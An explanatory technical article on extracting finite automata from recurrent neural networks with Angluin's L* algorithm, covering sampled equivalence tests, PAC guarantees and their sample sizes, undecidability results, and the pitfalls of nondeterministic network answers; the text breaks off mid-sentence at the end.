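# Sampled equivalence tests for extracting automata from neural networks

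## Learning an automaton by questioning a network

Automaton extraction converts a trained neural network into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, in good cases few enough to draw on a page. It applies to networks that read a sequence of symbols and answer yes or no, for instance to whether a series of system events looks like an intrusion. Neither the weights of such a network nor a good test score shows which rule it follows. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained networks to 100% accuracy on training and test data for simple languages, yet found other inputs that some of the networks misclassified.

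Their method builds on L*, the algorithm from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). L* constructs an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the target language, and whether a proposed automaton recognizes exactly that language. A trained network can easily supply answers to the first kind, but hardly at all to the second.

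### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. The strings over Σ = {a, b} include a, abba and the empty string λ, which has no symbols. A language is any set of strings. The example below uses (ab)*, the language of all strings formed by repeating ab zero or more times: λ, ab, abab and so on.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every state and symbol. It reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts the string if the last symbol leaves the DFA in an accepting state. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

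The symmetric difference of two languages, L₁ ⊕ L₂, is the set of strings that belong to exactly one of them. Two machines are equivalent when the symmetric difference of their languages is empty.

A recurrent network with a yes/no output works much like a DFA. It starts from a fixed state vector and computes a new one from the current vector and each incoming symbol. After the last symbol, a classifier maps the final vector to "accept" or "reject". Weiss and colleagues describe the result as a deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine. The strings the network accepts form its language, which may differ from the intended language that the training data came from. The goal of extraction is to recover the network's language, including its mistakes.

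### A run of L* on (ab)*

In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete DFA, the hypothesis, and asks whether it accepts exactly the strings in the language. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis is wrong. Membership queries alone can never identify the language, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. With only equivalence queries, the learner could eventually identify it by trying every DFA in turn, but this would be far too slow.

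*Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) works through a run of L* on the language (ab)*. L* keeps a table of membership answers. Each cell holds 1 if the row's string followed by the column's string belongs to the language, and 0 if not. The upper rows stand for states found so far, and the lower rows extend each upper row's string by one symbol.

At the start the only column is λ, the only upper row is λ, and the lower rows are a and b. The answers are 1 for λ and 0 for a and b. No upper row looks like row a, so a hypothesis would have no state to move to after reading a. L* therefore moves a to the upper part and adds aa (answer 0) and ab (answer 1) below. Every lower row now has a match above, and the algorithm can read off its first hypothesis, which has two states:

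- the start state accepts, and both symbols lead from it to the second state;
- the second state rejects; a stays there and b leads back to the start.

This hypothesis classifies λ, a, b, aa, ab and ba correctly. On bb it moves to the second state and back, and accepts. Since bb is not in (ab)*, the equivalence query returns it as a counterexample.

L* adds bb and its prefix b to the upper rows, and their missing one-symbol extensions to the lower rows. The table now contains a contradiction. Rows a and b look the same, yet ab belongs to the language and bb does not, so a and b cannot lead to the same state. A new column for b separates them:

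| Part | Row string | followed by λ | followed by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | λ | 1 | 0 |
| upper | a | 0 | 1 |
| upper | b | 0 | 0 |
| upper | bb | 0 | 0 |
| lower | aa | 0 | 0 |
| lower | ab | 1 | 0 |
| lower | ba | 0 | 0 |
| lower | bba | 0 | 0 |
| lower | bbb | 0 | 0 |

The upper rows have three different patterns, so the corrected automaton has three states. From the accepting start state, a leads to a second state and b leads to a dead state. From the second state, b leads back to the start and a leads to the dead state. No symbol leads out of the dead state. The second equivalence query returns yes. The whole run needed membership answers for 14 different strings, none longer than four symbols.

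### The guarantee for regular languages

If the language is regular and every answer is exact, L* always stops and returns the smallest DFA for the language, which is unique. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) derives this uniqueness from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two strings are equivalent if no continuation puts one in the language and the other outside it. The theorem states that a language is regular exactly when its strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that its smallest DFA has one state per class.

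The number of equivalence queries is at most m, the number of states of the minimal DFA. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove this for a version of L* that keeps one string per state and never keeps two whose rows agree. Strings with different rows lead to different states of the minimal DFA, so the algorithm keeps at most m strings. It starts with one and gains at least one from each counterexample, so it needs at most m − 1 counterexamples to reach a correct hypothesis.

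The gain comes from a search along the counterexample. Let w be a counterexample with n symbols. For a given i from 0 to n, the learner replaces the first i symbols of w with the kept string for the state that the hypothesis reaches after them, then asks whether the resulting string belongs to the language. At i = 0 the string is w itself, so the answer is correct for w. At i = n the answer agrees with the hypothesis, which is wrong on w. The answer must therefore change between some i and i + 1, and binary search finds such an i in about log n queries. At that point, the hypothesis assigns two strings to the same state even though appending the rest of w to each gives different answers.

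For bb, the answer flips at the first symbol. The hypothesis treats b like a, so the search replaces bb, which is not a member, with ab, which is. This makes b a new state, separated from a by the continuation b. The table above gained the same column.

This version needs at most m log n + m²(1 + |Σ|) membership queries in total, where |Σ| is the number of symbols and n is the length of the longest counterexample. For 100 states and two symbols, the second term is 30,000, a modest number for a computer. Learning from a fixed set of labelled strings is much harder. Mayr notes that finding the smallest DFA that fits an arbitrary set of them is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

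### What the membership queries already cover

Filling the table also tests the network. Except in the search along counterexamples, every membership query in the lecture notes' version is a kept string followed by at most one further symbol and then a continuation from the columns. By the time L* proposes a hypothesis, it has therefore tested every known state and every one-symbol step out of it. In the run on (ab)*, the first table covered every string of up to two symbols except ba and bb.

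An equivalence query matters most when all short strings get the same membership answer. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* gives the example of strings over {a, b} in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The strings λ, a and b are all non-members, so the table closes at once and the first hypothesis is a single state that rejects everything. L* then has no more membership queries to make until an equivalence query returns a counterexample, the shortest of which is bbb. From bbb, L* builds a two-state hypothesis that also rejects everything. It needs a second counterexample, again bbb, to reach the correct four-state DFA.

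The same pattern holds for larger divisors. If the number of b's must leave a remainder of 29 when divided by 30, the language contains no string shorter than 29 symbols, and L* keeps the hypothesis "reject everything" until something outside the table supplies a string with enough b's. A weak equivalence test would accept that hypothesis.

### Why a network cannot answer the equivalence query

Running the network once answers a membership query, but no finite number of runs can justify answering yes to an equivalence query, because there are infinitely many strings to compare.

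Two DFAs can be compared despite this infinity. A program can run both side by side and list the pairs of states they reach. With m and n states there are at most m × n pairs, and the languages differ exactly when a reachable pair contains one accepting and one rejecting state. There is no such short list for a network. Weiss and colleagues called the comparison "likely to be intractable", and it has been proved hard for several kinds of network. These hardness results depend heavily on how precisely the network stores its numbers.

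No algorithm can decide equivalence in every case for recurrent networks with unlimited precision. The argument starts from a theorem by Siegelmann and Sontag, restated in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017). For any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program), there is a recurrent network over the one-letter alphabet {a} with a special neuron. If the machine halts after T steps, the neuron is 1 after T letters and 0 at all other times. If the machine never halts, the neuron stays at 0.

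A network that accepts whenever that neuron is at 1 accepts one string if the program halts and none if it runs forever. A procedure that could decide whether this network is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The argument covers single-layer networks with rational weights and neurons that clip their values to between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues extend the construction to ReLU neurons, which only replace negative values with 0, by using the difference of two neurons in place of the single neuron.

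*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) objects that constructions of this kind assume arbitrary precision and unlimited computation steps, whereas networks in practice take one step per input symbol. It also describes them as unlikely to emerge from ordinary training. The objection about steps matters little here, since the network takes T steps on a string of T letters, but the objection about precision does limit the result.

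Chen and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide whether two single-layer ReLU language models with rational weights assign the same probability to every string. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves the same for one such model and a probabilistic DFA. Comparing only strings up to a given length makes the problem decidable but EXP-hard, so the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case.

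They list as open the problem of deciding whether an ordinary DFA accepts exactly the strings to which the model gives at least a chosen weight. For ReLU models, their own results seem to show that this is undecidable. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether the set of such strings is empty, which is the special case where the DFA rejects everything.

**Recurrent networks with fixed precision.** A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network running on one has finitely many states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with D state dimensions and k bits per dimension equals a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. This holds for any transition function. The network's language is therefore regular, so in principle the guarantee of L* applies and listing pairs of states would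 decide equivalence. But 100 dimensions of 32 bits each give 2^3200 states, a 964-digit number, which is far too many to list.

**State space models** also pass a state along the sequence, but update it by a linear rule. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied whether such a model accepts any string. This again amounts to comparing the model with an automaton that rejects everything, so a full equivalence check is at least as hard. The problem is undecidable with unlimited precision, and even when precision grows only with the logarithm of the string length. With a constant number of bits, it is PSPACE-complete for diagonal models, in which each state coordinate evolves separately within a layer. All known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is still NP-complete when the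 check is restricted to strings up to a length written in unary, which keeps the limit no larger than the problem description.

**Transformers.** Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other position instead of a weighted mixture. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string, or whether two of them are equivalent, is EXPSPACE-complete, even at fixed precision. The shortest accepted string can be doubly exponentially long in the transformer's size, and finding it by trying strings in order of length would then be infeasible.

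Making the network small does not help in general either. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks that have at most four neurons per layer and take their own output as their next input. Deciding whether some starting point in a given region leads to a target region is NP-complete if the step limit is written in unary, NEXP-complete if it is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit. These networks read no symbols after the start, so the theorem is not itself about DFAs and strings.

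These are all worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be far easier to compare. Still, no general procedure can reliably confirm that a hypothesis matches a network with a practical amount of computation. Some networks with unlimited precision match no DFA, and L* may never stop on them. The usual alternative is a sampled equivalence test, which runs the hypothesis and the network on random strings and returns any disagreement as a counterexample. If it finds none, it accepts the hypothesis. The resulting automaton is "probably approximately correct" with respect to the distribution from which the strings were drawn. Weiss and colleagues mention random sampling as an option but note that finding a disagreement may take a long time when the hypothesis and the network are already similar.

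## Replacing the equivalence query with a test on random strings

The idea of testing a hypothesis on random examples predates L*. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) credits it to Knobe and Knobe (1976), in *A Method for Inferring Context-free Grammars*. Context-free grammars are sets of rewriting rules that can describe nested structures such as matched brackets. According to Mayr, Angluin proposed random testing for L* in the 1987 paper, for cases where nobody can compare the hypothesis and target exactly. In the 1988 paper, Angluin extends the proposal to any algorithm that learns exactly from equivalence queries. Angluin considers a human expert who can classify single examples but may not be able to judge a whole hypothesis, and writes that a random test "may be a practical substitute" in that case.

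A random test can miss a difference, so the learner can no longer guarantee an exact result. Angluin took a weaker standard of success from Leslie Valiant's theory of learning.

### Valiant's criterion

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) studies what a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps without being explicitly programmed. The targets are Boolean functions, which map a list of true/false variables to yes or no. The learner can call two routines. EXAMPLES returns a random positive example, an input on which the target function gives yes. ORACLE classifies any input the learner submits, much like a membership query.

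The random examples follow some fixed probability distribution, which the learner need not know. A class of functions is learnable if a single algorithm succeeds for every function in the class and every distribution. Valiant defined success with one number, h. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must produce a program that never accepts a negative example and rejects a random positive example with probability at most 1/h. The running time must be polynomial in the number of variables, the size of the target program, and h.

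Valiant uses an urn to illustrate why such a demand can be met for every distribution at once. The urn holds a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) random draws, the types that have not turned up make up less than 1/h of the marbles, with probability above 1 − 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. The bound holds whatever the proportions are, because types that rarely turn up also make up few of the marbles.

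Valiant remarked that two parameters would be more precise than one, and that other applications might allow wrong answers in both directions. Angluin's version uses two parameters, ε and δ, and allows both kinds of wrong answer. It has a single distribution D over all inputs, positive and negative, and a routine that draws an input from D and labels it correctly. The error is the probability that an input drawn from D belongs to the learned set or the target set, but not both. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if it always stops and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a set whose error is at most ε.

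Some definitions measure error under a single distribution. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, instead use one distribution for positive examples and another for negative ones, and require an error below ε on each. They note that the same classes are learnable in polynomial time under either definition. For a particular extracted automaton, however, the two definitions can give very different results, because a single distribution may give almost no weight to the strings that the network accepts.

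### The procedure

For a neural network, the labelling routine is easy to build. A program draws a string from D and runs the network on it. The user has to choose D, because a trained network does not come with a distribution over strings. The user also sets ε and δ, the tolerated error and the tolerated risk of exceeding it. The extraction then goes as follows:

1. Run L* with the network answering the membership queries, until L* proposes its next hypothesis. Call this hypothesis number i, counting from 1.
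2. Draw a new string from D, independently of all earlier draws.
3. Run the hypothesis and the network on the string. If they disagree, give the string to L* as a counterexample and go back to step 1.
4. If they agree, repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test has compared qᵢ strings. If no disagreement has turned up by then, stop and return the hypothesis.

The number of strings in the i-th test is

qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉,

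where ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.

Mayr uses this test to extract automata from recurrent networks. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) describes the same way of replacing the equivalence query, as background to learning the input format of a parser, the part of a program that checks and reads its input. Equivalence queries can almost never be answered exactly for either a parser or a network.

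Nothing else in L* has to change. Angluin requires an exact learner to succeed with any valid counterexample, so one found at random will do, and every disagreement in step 3 is a valid counterexample. If the network's language has a minimal DFA with m states, L* therefore still proposes at most m hypotheses. The only new kind of mistake is that L* may stop too early.

### Why the guarantee holds

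Suppose the i-th hypothesis has error p > ε. A string drawn from D reveals a disagreement with probability p, so it fails to reveal one with probability 1 − p < 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so the probability that all qᵢ strings fail is less than (1 − ε)^qᵢ.

Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this probability is below e^(−εqᵢ). The formula for qᵢ makes εqᵢ at least ln(1/δ) + i ln 2. Substituting that value gives

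(1 − ε)^qᵢ ≤ e^(−ln(1/δ) − i ln 2) = δ/2ⁱ.

A hypothesis with too large an error thus passes the first test with probability at most δ/2, the second with probability at most δ/4, and so on. The run returns a bad automaton only if a bad hypothesis passes one of the tests. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

Adding the probabilities gives a valid upper bound even though the tests influence each other through the counterexamples they supply, because the bound doesn't require the events to be independent.

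The proof holds for any D, any network architecture and any number of possible strings, provided the run stops. The run is certain to stop only if the network's language is regular.

The formula numbers the tests from 1. If a program numbers them from 0, the shares become δ, δ/2, δ/4 and so on, which add up to 2δ instead of δ. Such a program should use i + 1 in place of i.

### Fresh strings and growing samples

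The bound (1 − ε)^qᵢ applies to a hypothesis fixed before the test draws its strings, so each test draws new ones. The i-th hypothesis depends on the earlier samples, since their counterexamples helped to build it, but the new strings are independent of both those samples and the hypothesis.

The calculation above would not apply if the user drew one set of strings at the start and reused it for every test. L* would keep receiving counterexamples from this set until a hypothesis agreed with the network on all of it. That hypothesis would pass the test regardless of its error on other strings, because L* had used the same set to correct its hypotheses.

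A different calculation can justify reusing strings if the user knows in advance how large the automaton can get. For example, a DFA with ten states over two symbols has 20 transitions with ten possible targets each, and each state either accepts or rejects, so there are at most 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about 10²³, such DFAs. The sample must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every DFA whose error rate exceeds ε disagrees with the network on at least one sampled string. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 5,598 strings. But a user extracting an automaton from a network rarely knows beforehand how many states the automaton will have.

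Even if every test uses fresh strings, the risk of a false pass accumulates over the tests. With ε = 0.01, a hypothesis whose error is just over 1% passes a test of 300 strings with a probability of about 4.9%, which is acceptable for a single test at δ = 0.05. If L* proposes ten such hypotheses, the probability that at least one passes its 300-string test is about 40%. For 96 hypotheses, it is about 99%. The sample size must therefore grow from one test to the next so that the total risk stays below δ, however many tests the run needs.

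### How many strings the tests take

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test uses 369 strings, and each later test uses about 69 more than the one before. The tenth uses 993, and ten full tests together use 6,813.

Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only about 391 strings to each test. Reducing ε has a larger effect, since the sample size is proportional to 1/ε. With ε = 0.001, the first test takes 3,689 strings. The test needs so few strings because it only has to find one disagreement, whereas measuring an error rate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² strings.

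The halving shares δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 are convenient for the proof but wasteful in long runs. Any shares that add up to at most δ give the same guarantee. One alternative is to make the i-th share proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the i-th share is 6δ/(π²i²), and the i-th test needs

⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6) + 2 ln i)⌉

strings. This number grows with the logarithm of i, whereas Angluin's grows in proportion to i. The two schedules compare as follows for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

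| Test | Strings with shares δ/2ⁱ | Strings with shares proportional to 1/i² |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 369 | 350 |
| 2nd | 439 | 488 |
| 5th | 647 | 672 |
| 10th | 993 | 810 |
| 96th | 6,954 | 1,263 |
| first 10 together | 6,813 | 6,519 |
| first 96 together | about 351,500 | about 102,700 |

The halving shares need slightly fewer strings from the second test to the fifth, and more from the sixth onwards. A user who limits the number of tests in advance can divide δ equally among the tests. With a limit of 96, each test then uses 757 strings, or 72,672 in total.

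These totals are upper limits, since a test ends at its first disagreement and only the last test has to run in full. A poor hypothesis can fail quickly. In the worked example, the first hypothesis for (ab)* wrongly accepts five of the 16 strings of length four: aaab, abbb, baab, bbab and bbbb. If D is uniform over these 16 strings, the test needs 3.2 draws on average to find a counterexample, and the probability that the hypothesis passes all 369 draws is about 10⁻⁶⁰.

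Most of the strings are spent testing hypotheses that are nearly right. Finding a counterexample to a hypothesis with an error of 2% takes 50 draws on average, and the final hypothesis, if it is correct, is tested on all qᵢ strings. For a network whose minimal DFA has 100 states, the last test takes at most 7,232 strings under Angluin's schedule. With a two-symbol alphabet, that is well below the roughly 30,000 membership queries calculated earlier, so the sampled test need not take up most of the computation.

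### Why the conversion does not work in reverse

Random examples can replace equivalence queries, but Angluin shows that replacing random examples with equivalence queries can be impractically slow. In the example used to show this, each target is a set containing exactly one n-bit string, and the learner may propose only such sets.

Suppose the target is {x} and the learner proposes {y}. The two sets differ on x and on y, so either string is a valid counterexample. In the worst case the learner always gets y, which rules out only {y}. It may then need 2ⁿ − 1 equivalence queries, or 1,048,575 for n = 20. Membership queries do not help, since the answer can be no for every string until only one is left.

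With random examples, the learner draws q = ⌈(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + n ln 2)⌉ labelled strings. If one of them is positive, it must be x, and the learner returns {x}. Otherwise, the learner returns {y} for any string y it did not draw.

This works because any fairly likely string will almost certainly have appeared. A string with probability ε/2 or more is absent from all q draws with probability at most e^(−εq/2), which is at most δ/2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ strings, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every string with probability ε/2 or more has appeared. In that case, if x has not appeared, then x and y each have probability below ε/2. The sets {x} and {y} differ only on these two strings, so the error is below ε. For n = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the method takes 3,372 strings. At most 200 strings can have probability ε/2 or more, so a slightly sharper count shows that 1,659 are enough for any n with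 the same ε and δ.

Part of the gap comes from unhelpful counterexamples. In *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, Angluin and Dohrn (2017) studied equivalence queries that return a random counterexample from a known distribution. For any finite class of N possible targets, their algorithm needs at most log₂ N queries on average, compared with on the order of N in the worst case with arbitrary counterexamples. In the one-string example, if x and y are equally likely, a random counterexample to {y} is x half the time, in which case the learner is finished.

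Angluin stresses that the lower bounds also depend strongly on the restriction on proposals. If the learner could propose the empty set, the only possible counterexample would be x, so one equivalence query would identify it. L* can make this proposal as a one-state DFA that rejects every string. If a network accepts only one string, an exact equivalence query on this DFA would reveal that string at once. A sampled test reveals the string only by drawing it, and if the string is improbable under D, the test will probably accept the DFA. The PAC guarantee permits this because the DFA's error is then small.

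Blum proved in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* that the reverse substitution can fail even when the learner may propose anything it can evaluate efficiently. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Blum uses such a function to build an exponentially long sequence of strings with yes/no labels. Given one string of the sequence, a learner can easily compute any later string and its label, but no efficient method can work out a string's label from the strings after it.

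Equivalence queries can return counterexamples that start at the end of the sequence and move backwards. Each new label is then unpredictable, so the learner is wrong nearly half the time, even with membership queries. With random examples, the learner keeps the earliest positive string it has seen and computes forward from there. After m random examples, only about 1/(m + 1) of the probability is likely to lie before the earliest string in the sample. A sample of (1/ε) ln(1/δ) strings is enough, which is 300 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

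### What membership queries add

A user could try to do without L* by labelling a large random sample with the network and fitting a DFA to it. By the same count as for ten states, about 99,300 strings are enough for DFAs with 100 states over two symbols, at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Any such DFA that agrees with the whole sample would meet the PAC criterion. Finding one is hard, however, because fitting the smallest DFA to an arbitrary set of labelled strings is NP-complete.

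That result leaves open whether another kind of model could predict the labels just as well and be easier to find. Kearns and Valiant prove that any polynomial-time algorithm for learning DFAs from random examples could be used to break RSA, a widely used encryption system, and to factor certain large numbers. This holds even if the algorithm predicts only slightly better than random guessing, and whatever form its hypothesis takes, as long as a computer can evaluate the hypothesis in polynomial time. Learning DFAs from random examples is therefore hard if these cryptographic problems are hard.

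Kearns and Valiant's argument starts from public-key encryption. Alice publishes a function f that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret the information needed to reverse it. An eavesdropper, Eve, can choose as many messages x as she likes and compute f(x) for each. Every pair (f(x), x) is an example of the decryption function, with the encrypted text as input and the message as output. If the encryption is secure, Eve cannot learn this function efficiently from such examples, because she could then read Alice's mail. Yet the function is not complicated, since Alice can compute it easily with her secret. Kearns and Valiant then look for the simplest functions that are still this hard to learn, and arrive at classes that include small DFAs without loops.

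With membership queries, Eve could pick any encrypted text and get it decrypted, which she cannot do in this setting. Such queries make the difference for DFAs, which, as Blum notes, are learnable from counterexamples and membership queries together, but not from random examples alone.

When a random string of 50 symbols reveals an error, L* can search along the string and locate a state that it must split with only about six membership queries. A learner that relied on random examples would get the strings in those queries only if they were drawn by chance. If D is uniform over strings of 50 symbols from a two-letter alphabet, the probability of drawing any given string is about 10⁻¹⁵.

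Some targets cannot be learned efficiently even with membership queries. Valiant gives the example of an encryption scheme that stays secure even if an attacker can have any chosen text encrypted. The encryption function is easy to compute, but no efficient learner can approximate it, even if it can query inputs of its choice. L* succeeds on regular languages because a table of manageable size can capture a small DFA completely. If a network computed one output bit of such a scheme and that bit was itself hard to predict, random strings would keep producing counterexamples, and L* would keep adding states without getting noticeably closer to the network in any feasible running time.

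## What "probably approximately correct" does and does not say

With the sampled test, the probability that a run returns an automaton with error above ε under D is at most δ. The proof depends on five conditions: the draws are independent, they all come from the same D, each test draws a new sample, the network always classifies a given string the same way, and the run stops. A program can violate any of these without producing an error message.

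### The random strings

The proof multiplies the probabilities that single draws miss a disagreement, which is valid only if the draws are independent. If a faulty generator returns the same string 369 times, the test makes only one distinct comparison. A hypothesis with an error of 20% then has an 80% chance of passing, instead of about 10⁻³⁶. Milder dependence is easy to introduce by accident, for example by drawing a few long strings and testing all their prefixes. If the 369 strings are prefixes of ten independent draws, we can safely count only the ten draws. At δ = 0.05, the first test then guarantees an error of at most 31%, instead of 1%.

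If D changes during a test, the proof still works for the average of the distributions, because the inequality 1 − p ≤ e^(−p) applies to each draw separately. It does not give the same bound for each distribution. When one string in ten comes from a second distribution, a 10% error rate on that distribution adds only one percentage point to the average error. If D changes between tests, the guarantee applies to the D of the last test. A user may therefore move to longer strings as the hypotheses improve, provided they choose the distribution for each test before drawing its strings.

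A test can repeat an earlier test's strings if the random number generator restarts from the same seed, the number that determines its sequence. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the neural network library PyTorch, describes fixing the seed to make results repeatable. Fixing it once at the start of a run does no harm, but if the test function resets the generator to that seed at every call, each test begins with the same strings. Reusing strings is safe only with a larger sample, as in the earlier count for ten-state DFAs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the general size as (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)), where H is a finite set that contains every possible hypothesis.

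### The network's answers

Some networks do not define a language. Suppose a network outputs a probability of 0.7 that a string is valid, and the program accepts the string at random with that probability. It will then accept the same string in about seven runs out of ten. Accepting every string that scores above 0.5 removes this source of randomness, but rounding can still change the answer.

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) examines how this makes language models' outputs hard to reproduce. The order can depend on how many inputs the program processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that a routine may split a sum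 differently for different batch shapes, and so return slightly different numbers for the same input. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that processing an input in a batch may give a different result from processing it alone, and that results may differ between processors and graphics cards. Recurrent networks can also behave non-deterministically in some versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards.

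Such differences are tiny, and they change a yes/no answer only when the score is very close to the threshold. They can still affect extraction, because a program may well run membership queries one at a time but run the test strings in batches for speed. A string near the threshold can then be a counterexample in the batch but match the hypothesis when L* queries it alone. The search along the counterexample may then find no point where the answer changes.

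The sampling calculation mostly still holds when answers are unstable, because it only requires that each draw independently reveals a disagreement with a probability above ε. L* is more fragile, since it treats every answer as final. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) defines a conflict as a pair of answers that no automaton of the intended kind can produce, and notes that standard learners cannot recover from one. The usual workaround is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. If 1% of answers are wrong at random, 30,000 membership queries give about 300 wrong answers. A majority of three reduces this to about nine, and a majority of five to about 0.3. In experiments with noisy answers, on automata that produce an output after each symbol, learners with this workaround succeeded in 79.5% of cases. Ferreira and colleagues reached 95.5%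 by storing all observations outside the learner and rebuilding its table after a conflict.

Random errors can also make a correct hypothesis fail. If 1% of answers are wrong, a perfect hypothesis passes a test of 369 strings only 2.5% of the time.

Voting does little for a string whose score lies almost exactly on the threshold, because the network's answers for it split evenly. A simpler remedy is to run every string in the same way, on the same hardware and in the same batch shape, and to store the first answer. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, store answers in their experiments on noisy devices. L* then has a consistent target, and the guarantee applies to the stored answers, but the target may no longer be regular. Ye and colleagues prove that if random errors flip the label of each string independently,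 almost surely no program can list the members of the resulting language, so no DFA matches it.

### Runs that do not stop

Angluin requires a PAC learner to always stop, whereas Mayr's guarantee applies to a learner only "if it terminates". The two requirements are equivalent for a regular language. For other languages, the proof still limits the probability that the learner stops with a bad automaton, but it sets no minimum on the probability that the learner returns a good one.

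Some users cannot wait indefinitely, so they limit the number of states, rounds or hours. If L* reaches the limit, its current automaton has either failed its last test or not yet been tested, so the guarantee does not cover that automaton.

### What a small error allows

The error under D is the sum of D(w) over all strings w on which the automaton and the network disagree. A bound on this sum guarantees little about any single string. If the error is at most ε, the automaton must agree with the network on every string whose probability under D exceeds ε, but there are fewer than 1/ε such strings, and it may disagree on any other. Servedio notes that in learning generally, ruling out very rare "corner cases" could require seeing every possible input.

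If a class of strings C has probability D(C), the automaton may be wrong on up to a share ε/D(C) of it. With ε = 1%, for example, it may be wrong on half of a class that makes up 2% of D. It may be wrong on all of a class with a probability of ε or less, even if the class contains infinitely many strings. Ye and colleagues studied models of protocols in which the opening sequence aaa makes success impossible. Their distribution adds another symbol with probability 0.99, and all symbols are equally likely. With ten symbols, strings that begin with aaa make up just under 0.1% of D. At their setting of ε = 0.5%, an automaton could misclassify all of these strings and still meet the criterion.

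A small error does not determine the number of states either. For example, the minimal DFA for the language of strings whose number of b's leaves remainder 29 when divided by 30 has 30 states. If D contains only strings of up to 20 symbols, the one-state automaton that rejects everything still has zero error. When the network's language is regular and the answers are exact, L*'s hypotheses never have more states than the minimal DFA, and any hypothesis with the same number of states is correct.

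A second run draws different strings, so it may find different counterexamples and return a different automaton. In one of Mayr's experiments, 20 runs on the same network produced six different automata, though all of these runs ended when they reached a limit on the number of states. If two runs return automata with an error of at most ε, the automata disagree on a string drawn from D with probability at most 2ε.

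### Carrying the result to another distribution

Learning theorists call the PAC criterion "distribution-free" because the guarantee holds for whichever D the user picks, but the automaton from one run may have a large error under a different distribution. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest. Only an exact match has a small error under every distribution, because if the automaton is wrong on a single string w, a distribution that always returns w gives it an error of 100%.

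The result does carry over, at a price, if the new distribution D′ never gives a string more than c times its old probability. Suppose D′(w) ≤ c·D(w) for every string w. Then

error under D′ = Σ D′(w) ≤ c · Σ D(w) ≤ cε,

where both sums run over the strings on which the automaton and the network disagree. Restricting D to a class C multiplies the probabilities in it by 1/D(C), which gives the share ε/D(C) from above. A user who knows c in advance can divide ε by it. To guarantee an error of 1% under D′ with c = 100, the first test at δ = 0.05 needs 36,889 strings instead of 369.

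If D gives a string zero probability and D′ gives it a positive probability, no finite c exists and no bound follows. For example, the first hypothesis for (ab)* was wrong on bb but right on the six other strings of up to two symbols. If D is uniform over those six, the error under D is zero, and the test will accept the hypothesis however many strings it draws. If D′ returns bb with probability t and one of the other six strings otherwise, the error under D′ is t, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

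Even a finite c can be too large to help. Let D be uniform over strings of 50 symbols from {a, b}, and let D′ choose a with a probability of 0.6 at each position. The string of 50 a's is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times as likely under D′ as under D. With ε = 0.1% the rule gives a bound of 910%, which is no bound at all. It helps to treat the extreme strings separately. For any c,

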